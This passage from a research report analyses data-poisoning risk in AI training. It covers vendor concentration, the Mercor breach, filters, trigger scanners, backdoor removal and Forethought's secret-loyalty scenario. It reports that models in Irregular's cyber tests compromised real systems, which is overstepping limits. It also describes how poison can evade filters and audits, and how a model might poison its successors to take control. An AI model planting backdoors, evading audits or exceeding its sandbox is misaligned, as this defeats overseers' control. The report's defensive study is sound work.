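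Rolling back is simple when one bad version follows a good one, as with GPT-4o. At one release every five hours, a developer would produce about 34 versions in a week, each trained from the one before. If staff discovered a backdoor after a week, they would have to find the last clean version and discard everything that later versions had learned. They would also have to delete the poisoned ratings from storage, or the next training run could reintroduce the backdoor.

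A developer cannot train on user data it no longer holds. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceXAI turned off default data retention on 12 July 2026 for the terminal tool that first had the name Grok Build, and began deleting the coding data it had kept. The company acted for privacy reasons. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a security researcher had found the tool uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required.

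## Whether a few data vendors concentrate the risk

A stranger who rates a chatbot's answers can influence only the models of the company that runs it. A data vendor may sell to several competing developers, so one compromised vendor might affect many models at once. How likely this is depends on three separate claims:

- A few vendors hold most of the market.
- Several developers use the same vendor.
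- Several developers receive the same data.

A vendor's size doesn't determine how many developers receive the same poisoned data. A vendor that dominates the market could still make a different dataset for every customer, while a company with ten employees could sell the same poisoned environment to every large developer.

### How much of the market a few vendors hold

Revenue figures exist for three of the large vendors, though not for the same year:

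| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | $1 billion to $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Scale | $870 million to more than $1.4 billion | 2024 |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 |

The lower figures for Surge and Scale come from TBPN's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* gives the higher figure for Surge, and Kourabi and Patel give the higher one for Scale. The Mercor figure comes from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The summary adds that Mercor earned more in those six months than in all of 2025. Turing, which grew out of a business supplying software engineers, and Handshake, which recruits through a network of students and graduates, compete for the same work, but recent revenue figures for them are harder to find.

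The size of the whole market is uncertain too. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading AI lab spent roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. If five labs spent that much, the combined 2024 revenue of Surge and Scale would equal about 37% to 52% of the $5 billion total. The comparison is crude, because the years differ and some of the revenue came from other customers. It suggests that a few vendors hold a large part of the market, but not that they hold most of it.

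The leading vendors can also change quickly. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and OpenAI stopped buying from the company, according to TBPN. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave as well. Kourabi and Patel say that several labs mostly stopped using Scale to keep Meta from learning which data they wanted most, and that Surge and others took over the work. The labs were worried about leaks rather than poisoning, but leaving also ended their reliance on training data written by a company in which a rival had a large stake.

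Mercor has since grown fastest. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion in June 2026, and in November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026).

Dozens of small companies now sell environments alongside the large vendors. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reports that a few contracts can take such a company from nothing to $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly. Even at $2,000 per task, $10 million pays for 5,000 tasks, far more than the 200 that planted a backdoor in *Backdoors in RLVR*. A vendor with a tiny market share could therefore deliver enough poisoned tasks to harm its customers, so market share is a poor measure of the risk a vendor poses.

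Some of the small companies are joining the large ones. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment company that Mercor's chief executive had backed. Surge, Turing and Handshake also sell environments alongside their older business in human-labelled data. A developer that buys everything from one vendor has fewer companies to check, but an attacker inside that vendor could poison the example responses and the preference data together. In several of the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, poisoning both worked far better than poisoning either alone.

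### Developers that share a vendor

There is much better evidence that competing developers use the same vendors. Surge's customers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Mercor sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was also a Mercor customer until April 2026. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from model developers.

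Labs in different countries also share vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. EconoTimes reports that an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, to work for Chinese labs.

Customer lists don't show how much each developer buys. One developer might buy thousands of coding tasks from Mercor, while another buys a single set of medical questions. Buying habits also differ. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to push prices down, and is often a new company's first customer. They think OpenAI spends more than Anthropic but uses fewer vendors. According to The Information, a central team manages OpenAI's vendors, whereas at some other developers, individual teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts. A developer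 with such scattered contracts might not realise that two of its datasets came from the same supplier.

### Developers that receive the same data

Vendors sell environments and tasks either exclusively to one customer or to several. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much. A seller therefore needs four or five non-exclusive customers to earn what one exclusive customer would pay, and has a strong incentive to find them. A budget that covers 500 exclusive tasks would cover 2,000 to 2,500 shared ones.

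Kourabi and Patel report that most of the small environment companies work under exclusive contracts. If so, poisoned tasks would usually reach only one developer. Exclusivity mainly protects that developer's competitors, since the developer itself still receives whatever poison the tasks contain. A developer would pay four or five times as much for exclusivity to keep its methods private or gain an advantage, but would have little reason to pay that much to protect other companies.

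An exclusive dataset may also share parts with other products. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. A vendor could write new tasks for each customer but run them all in the same copy of an office program. If someone planted false text or a selective fault in that copy, it would reach every customer.

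Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, relays a Forbes report that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, publicly criticised Mercor in December 2026 for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed the sales but denied that the company was helping these customers copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. An earlier Forbes estimate, repeated in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, was about 2% for the second quarter, though the two figures may cover different periods.

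Either share is small for Mercor but large enough to matter to a customer. One per cent of its revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $6 million, which would pay for some 3,000 tasks even at $2,000 each. In a guide published in September, Mercor said that training on 1,928 of its tasks raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on a separate benchmark from 16.1% to 27.3%. A small delivery from one vendor can therefore noticeably change a very large model, although improving a model is different from planting a backdoor in it.

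The dispute confirms that American and Chinese developers share a supplier, but not that they received the same tasks. The accusation comes from companies that compete with Mercor. The overlap could grow, because Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

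### An example with five labs

A simple calculation separates the effect of using more vendors from the effect of sharing them. Suppose there are five labs, and each vendor has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that poisons its data. The vendors fail independently, and the poison always reaches every customer. If a lab uses $n$ vendors, the chance that it receives poison is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

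This gives 2% for one vendor and 9.6% for five. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance for each lab | Chance that poison reaches at least one lab | Chance that it reaches all five | Average number of labs affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab has its own vendor | 2% | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion | 0.10 |
| All five labs share one vendor | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.10 |
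| Every lab uses the same five vendors | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.48 |

When all five labs share a single vendor, each lab's own risk stays the same, and so does the average number of affected labs. Poisoning happens in fewer years, but when it does, it reaches all five labs. The chance of that rises from almost nothing to one in fifty. This calculation gives a lab that cares only about its own model no reason to avoid a vendor its rivals use, but a government worried about every major model failing in the same way has a very good reason to want labs to use different vendors.

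Using five vendors raises a lab's risk to 9.6%, whether or not other labs use the same ones. If every lab uses the same five, poison from any one of them reaches every lab. The real market is probably closest to this arrangement, though its vendors differ in size and most of the small ones have only a few customers.

Splitting the work among vendors still protects a lab against attacks that need a large share of the data. If each of five vendors supplies a fifth of a dataset and an attack needs 40% of it, attackers would have to compromise at least two vendors in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.4%, compared with 2% if a single vendor supplied everything.

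### When the assumptions change

A vendor with five major customers is a more attractive target than a vendor with one, so its chance of compromise may be above 2%. If it were 5%, each lab would face more risk than with its own vendor, and the average number of labs affected would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 per year. But the chance that poison reaches at least one lab would be 5%, lower than the 9.6% for separate vendors. Sharing is worse on that measure only if the shared vendor's chance of compromise exceeds 9.6%.

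A large vendor can also afford better security. If this cut its chance of compromise to 1%, every lab would benefit. But high revenue doesn't guarantee a large security team. Surge had only 110 employees when its revenue passed $1 billion. A large vendor also relies on more contractors. If one contractor in 10,000 were willing to tamper with data, a vendor with 40,000 contractors would have about four who were. Each could change only their own assigned work, so a large vendor might face frequent small compromises as well as a rare large one.

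Poison spreads less widely when a vendor tailors its data to each lab. Suppose all five labs share one vendor, but a compromise there has only a 50% chance of reaching each lab, independently of the others. Each lab's yearly risk falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance that poison reaches all five falls from 2% to about 0.06%. If the vendor makes separate tasks for each lab, an attacker who needs 200 poisoned tasks per lab has to plant 1,000 to reach all five. Each lab's training may also weaken a backdoor by a different amount. In *Kerkoporta*, the backdoor lost much of its effect when the agent used different tools.

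Data vendors use much of the same software, so they may not fail independently. Diversifying vendors protects the industry much less if the vendors depend on the same program. Suppose five labs each use a different vendor, and each vendor has about a 2% chance per year of being compromised. If those risks were independent, the chance of poison reaching all five labs in a year would be about 3 in a billion. If half of each vendor's risk came from a shared program whose failure compromises all five vendors at once, the chance would be about 1%.

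### A fault that reached four labs

The best real example of one supplier's fault affecting several labs comes from testing rather than training data. Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, runs simulated computer networks in which developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, a setting left its test environment open to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during these tests.

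Irregular called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google later turned out to be a fourth affected customer.

This was an accident, and nobody has reported that it altered any training data. It shows that competing labs can receive the same fault from a common supplier, which is close to the case in the calculation where a compromise reaches every customer. A network setting probably spreads more easily than a poisoned task, since a supplier can use the same setting for every customer but write different tasks for each. A fault planted in a shared environment would be a closer comparison to a poisoned task.

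Irregular told the labs about the problem in late July, but they disclosed it separately, and Google was last, in September. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem. If a data vendor found poisoned data and also refused to say whether other customers were affected, a customer it had not told could keep training on that data.

Labs can't easily avoid such a supplier when few companies have the necessary skills. An industry executive describes Irregular as one of the few organisations that can do this work, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Ordinary labelling and coding tasks have many more suppliers.

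### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, an attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free, shared software library that connects applications to AI models from different companies. A hacking group called TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new releases. The group had apparently stolen a password or key from one of the developers, which it used to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

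LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the date as 27 March, but LiteLLM's account is first-hand and includes exact times. The malicious code searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. Users whose systems were set to install a particular older version were not affected.

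On 30 March a second group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, said it had stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. How it got the data is unclear, although security researchers think the two groups have worked together. Mercor's confirmed account is much shorter than the gang's:

| | What was said |
|---|---|
| Mercor confirmed | The LiteLLM attack had affected it, as "one of thousands of companies"; it had contained the incident and outside experts were investigating |
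| The attackers claimed | 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents |

The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

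The developers were more worried about their training methods. Mercor's files may have included the rules several competing labs use to select and label data. But Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, notes that outsiders did not know how much of the stolen material was training data rather than personal records or less important documents.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and had not resumed it by late July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, Anthropic made no public comment on its exposure, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage, according to The Next Web. Mercor's rapid growth in the same months suggests that most of its other customers stayed, so labs may keep sharing a vendor even after a breach exposes several of them at once.

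### From stealing data to changing it

These reports all describe theft, and none describes altered training data, so the breach is not a known case of poisoning. It is relevant to poisoning risk only if the attackers could also have changed the data Mercor delivered.

The attackers might have been able to alter Mercor's datasets. The malicious code looked for cloud keys and database passwords, and some of these allow changing files as well as reading them. Someone at a data vendor must have that kind of access to correct the company's datasets. LiteLLM advised affected users to treat every credential on their machines as stolen. But public accounts do not identify which of Mercor's credentials the attackers obtained or what access these gave, and copying four terabytes requires only permission to read.

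An attacker with write access would still have to change the right files before the customer downloaded them, and the changes would have to pass the customer's checks. Altering Mercor's copy after that would have no effect unless the customer downloaded it again. Six days passed between the LiteLLM attack and the gang's announcement, which is ample time to alter 200 tasks but perhaps too little to learn which 200 would plant a working backdoor.

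An extortion gang has to announce its theft to get paid, which gives customers a reason to investigate. A saboteur would want to stay silent and might copy very little. The lack of reported tampering is therefore only weak evidence that none took place at Mercor or the other companies that installed the malicious code.

The stolen material could also help with a later attack. Labelling rules would show an attacker what reviewers look for, and source code might reveal weaknesses in the platform. The thieves can alter the copy of the data they reportedly offered to more than one buyer for $1 million. Kannegieter expects developers trying to catch up with the leading labs, especially in China, to seek this data. Any developer that trained on it would have to trust the thieves not to have altered it.

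Getting hired may be an easier way to gain write access than breaking in. According to Forbes, Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives had worked for the company, using stolen credentials to get past its identity checks. Nobody has reported that they tampered with any data, and they may only have wanted the pay. An impostor with one account could change only the work assigned to it, much less than someone with a database password could. But the changes would be submitted as ordinary work, so there would be no break-in for the vendor or its customers to discover.

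## Whether screening, audits and in-house production offset the exposure

A developer that can't rely on its vendors to notice an impostor can look for poison in the data or in the finished model, or it can stop buying data and make its own. Each protection has its own gap:

| Protection | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where data came from | Items that someone changed, added or swapped after delivery | Poison that was already in the delivery |
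| Screening before training | Items that look harmful, odd or wrong | Items that look like good work |
| Tests of the trained model | Planted behaviour from any source | Behaviour whose trigger never comes up in the tests |
| Making data in-house | Nothing directly, but it shuts out the vendor's staff and anyone who hacks the vendor | Employees, and the models and software they use |

### Records of where data came from

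*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed record of a training run that would cover the identity and version of each dataset, the training code, the software environment, the main settings and the logs. The record would identify each file by a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character.

If a vendor signs each delivery in this way and an intruder later alters 200 tasks in storage, the digests will no longer match unless the intruder can also forge the vendor's signature. But a contractor's poisoned tasks would still match, because the contractor wrote them before the vendor signed the delivery.

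Records also help after poison is discovered, by showing which models trained on it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody can inspect a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. The developer would therefore have to return to an earlier copy and train again. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend recording which model wrote each synthetic example, since subliminal learning depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. They also recommend extra scrutiny of purchased data, but say more research is needed on how vendors could prove their data is sound.

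An insider could defeat the record by adding items it doesn't list. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a method that checks a random sample of the training and can prove that a run did not use particular data. A rough calculation shows why a sample can be enough. A million examples in batches of 128 make about 7,800 training steps, and 200 unlisted items, each in a different batch, would affect 200 steps. A verifier who checked 78 steps (1%) would have an 87% chance of checking at least one affected step.

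### Screening and the base rate

A filter misses some poisoned items and flags some clean ones. Flagging 1% of clean items sounds harmless, but when poison is rare, nearly everything the filter flags is clean. Let $s$ be the poison share, $t$ the fraction of poisoned items that the filter catches, and $f$ the fraction of clean items that it flags. The chance that a flagged item is poisoned is

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

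The table applies a filter with $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 1% to two datasets, each with 200 poisoned items.

| | Example responses | Reinforcement learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Poisoned items caught | 180 | 180 |
| Poisoned items missed | 20 | 20 |
| Clean items flagged | 9,998 | 98 |
| Chance that a flagged item is poisoned | 1.8% | 65% |

In the larger dataset, a reviewer would read about 57 flagged examples for every poisoned one. Reviewing all the flagged examples at five minutes each would take almost 850 hours, and many reviewers would stop trusting the filter long before they finished.

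The developer could delete the flagged items without reading them. Losing 1% of a million example responses would do little harm if the losses were random, but a filter can make most of its mistakes on one kind of data, as the word-frequency filter in *Insider Training* did with refusal data. Reinforcement learning tasks are too expensive to delete without checking. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, the 98 clean tasks would have cost between about $20,000 and $200,000.

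Records of which supplier provided each example can make a poor filter much more useful. Suppose twenty suppliers each delivered 50,000 of the million examples, and one of them supplied all the poison. The filter would flag about 500 examples from each honest supplier, give or take a few dozen, and about 680 from the dishonest one. The developer could then investigate one company instead of about 10,000 flagged examples. In practice, the excess would be harder to see because suppliers do different kinds of work, so their false-alarm rates would vary.

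An attacker can respond to a good filter by sending more poison. Banerjee and Aarne's pretraining example starts from the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would need a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens. That would still be 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model.

Post-training datasets leave much less room for this. To get 200 examples past the same filter, an attacker would have to submit 200,000. That is a fifth of the million-example dataset and four times what one of the twenty suppliers delivers. An accurate filter would therefore protect post-training far better than pretraining.

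Such a filter is hard to build because a careful attacker designs poisoned items that it misses, whereas the calculation assumes that every poisoned item is equally likely to be caught. The Phantom Transfer attack largely survived the eleven defences that Draganov and colleagues tried, and general-purpose safety filters missed nearly all directly poisoned agent trajectories.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping the filters secret so that attackers can't practise against them, and planting known bad items to check that the filters still work. These checks could expose an employee who quietly replaced a filter with a weaker one.

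### Scanning a model for a hidden trigger

A developer that fails to find poison in the data can still test the finished model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so in February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that tries to recover it from the model (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., *The Trigger in the Haystack*). They assume that the tester has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, and that the trigger is a fixed phrase the model learned through SFT.

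The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks words. Poisoned models often reproduce their training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention inside the network, the answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
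4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had learned to give one fixed response to the trigger, and six had learned to write insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
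| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner identified 36 of 41 models backdoored to give fixed responses (88%) and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It missed a model when the trigger was not in the collected fragments or did not rank among the top ten. It doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates a backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, it succeeded with a fragment that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

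The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Someone scanning thousands of downloaded models would need a very low rate, and this test is too small to establish one.

Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier. First, half of the examples used to plant the fixed response were poisoned, which made the model likely to memorise them. If a contractor poisoned 200 examples in a million, they might leave a much fainter trace. Second, the last step uses a different measure for each behaviour. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. A tester would therefore have to guess the kind of misbehaviour in advance, even though the search for candidate triggers doesn't require this.

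Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered the idea behind the scanner but not the full procedure, which uses formatting markers and a wider range of settings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a meaning-based trigger from a known planted action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

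Questioning the model does not make up for what other checks miss. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular person or organisation under certain conditions. Auditors with realistic access could not tell these models from normal ones by their behaviour. Direct questions never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took.

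Microsoft presents the scanner as one layer of defence and says it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the developer of a closed service can run it but customers can't. The developer is also best placed to act on the result.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer could also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that adds a second backdoor. The researchers first trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, when a trigger was present. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language.

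Then, acting as defenders, they trained a second backdoor into the agent, with a trigger and action they chose. Finally, they trained the agent to behave normally when it met the second trigger, hoping this would remove the original backdoor too.

In 15 of 115 runs, the second backdoor failed to take hold. In the other 100, adding it affected the original backdoor as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
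| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A developer who stopped at this point could leave the attacker with a working trigger for a different harmful action.

The final step removed most of what was left. When the researchers taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. When they taught it to name the second trigger and refuse, the backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. These cases under-represent backdoors that had persisted through the previous step, so the method may do worse in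 general.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When an agent had two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78. Training the defender's backdoor away then cleared the attacker's backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. The source of the poisoned examples mattered too. The researchers rebuilt five surviving backdoors with examples from a different teacher model, and four no longer survived. They treat this as a tendency because the sample is small, but it suggests that an attacker could look for examples that make a backdoor last.

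No original backdoor persisted when its trigger was of the same type as the defender's, for instance when both were languages. This result may depend on a phrase the poisoned agents wrote to announce the type of trigger they had noticed. Triggers of the same type shared that phrase, and a real attacker would have no reason to include one. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional training itself, because ordinary clean SFT weakened backdoors considerably in earlier experiments.

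The researchers could count successes only because they knew the original trigger. A developer who doesn't know it can't tell whether the backdoor is gone, has changed its action or was never there. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* calls for removal methods that provide verifiable evidence of success, which this method does not. The researchers also studied only one model and one test system.

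### Making the data in-house

A developer that makes its own data no longer depends on a vendor's honesty or security. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing" as developers built up their own data teams, though one founder's impression is weak evidence of how far the change has gone. The reasons Barber and Denain give are saving the vendor's profit margin, keeping training priorities confidential, and using the developer's own expertise in subjects such as AI research, but they do not list security against poisoning.

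Moving the work in-house replaces some potential attackers with others. If 50 contractors at a vendor produce 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks, and each contractor has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 39%. With the work split equally, each contractor produces 200 tasks, as many as *Backdoors in RLVR* needed to plant a backdoor. If ten employees do the work instead, each with a 0.2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest falls to 2%. These figures are invented, but employees are probably easier to vet than contractors and have more to lose.

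However, an employee may be able to change all 10,000 tasks, along with the grader and the filter meant to catch the changes. Making data in-house reduces exposure only if the developer also limits what each employee can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes to a dataset, storing data so nobody can overwrite it, and dividing work on the filters so no team understands them all. They concede that dividing the work slows people down and can make the filters worse. A developer can impose these rules on its own staff much more easily than on a vendor's.

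In-house data can still contain outsiders' work. Building tasks from users' problems lets users influence the training data again, unless account limits and other checks prevent it. In-house teams also download shared software, such as the library attackers used to reach Mercor.

Models do some of the in-house work instead of employees. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company uses its model Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. The update also considers the possibility that a model would poison its successors' training data. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

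### Forethought's proposals

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, centres on the possibility of a model tampering with its successors. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the note as rough and its conclusions as uncertain. The note presents the author's view of a future danger rather than a report of something that has happened.

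The note is about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly works for someone's benefit. In its scenario, an attacker poisons a model that can do AI research as well as human experts. The model then tampers with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty, until all systems powerful enough to seize control for the attacker have it. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee, a misaligned AI system, or some combination.

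A loyalty planted in a model might be active all the time or only after someone enters a password. The author also worries that an insider could use a password to remove a model's safety limits, then get its help with planting a loyalty in the next model.

Each step in this long chain could fail. Banerjee and Aarne, who share the concern, wrote that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this might change soon. Poisoning experiments have planted much simpler behaviour, such as favouring a country or sending data to a server.

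Forethought sorts possible defences into three plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent anyone from swapping a model in use for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep tamper-proof records of all training data | Yes | No | No |

The author suspects that the leading developers were at Plan C when the note appeared. Under that plan, an attacker would find it easier to replace the model than to poison its data. The note therefore allocates only about 5% of additional research effort to Plan C, compared with 55% to Plan B and 40% to Plan A. The author prefers Plan A in the long run but expects that developers may not have it ready if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

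In the proposed research, one team plants poison and another tries to find it. The teams take turns improving their methods to find out which extra protections the defenders need. One suggestion is to train several known passwords into a model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes an unknown one. Huang and colleagues later tested much the same idea with a single backdoor.

The note also includes a guess that behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results make that look too optimistic for loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions, though auditors would have more to notice in a model that constantly favoured someone.

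Plan A's records are meant to stop someone from inserting data without the developer's knowledge. A vendor's poisoned tasks would appear in those records as a normal purchase, so protection against them would depend on the filters and audits that the records support.

### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about how they check the data they buy. Anthropic's April 2026 account of its checks on training data in general is unusually detailed. Before training, the company looks for loopholes in its reinforcement learning environments and for mismatches between a prompt's instructions and what the grader rewards. It found and fixed many problems this way, but it knows the process missed others and has not measured how well the process works.

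Anthropic also monitors the model's attempts during reinforcement learning and uses the same tools to filter SFT data. This monitoring would have a good chance of catching the attack in *Backdoors in RLVR*. The description of the environment checks doesn't distinguish bought environments from Anthropic's own, so it's unclear whether a vendor's work gets extra scrutiny.

Anthropic says its protections cannot rule out data poisoning "definitively", but it would expect a backdoor from poisoned data to leave visible signs in post-training data or environments. Phantom Transfer is a counterexample to that expectation, at least for simple preferences in smaller models.

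The check for mismatches between prompts and graders would probably expose a grader that gave extra marks for one hotel chain when the prompt specified the cheapest room. It would be less likely to catch a simulated booking site whose pages failed for every other chain, because the grader would match the prompt.
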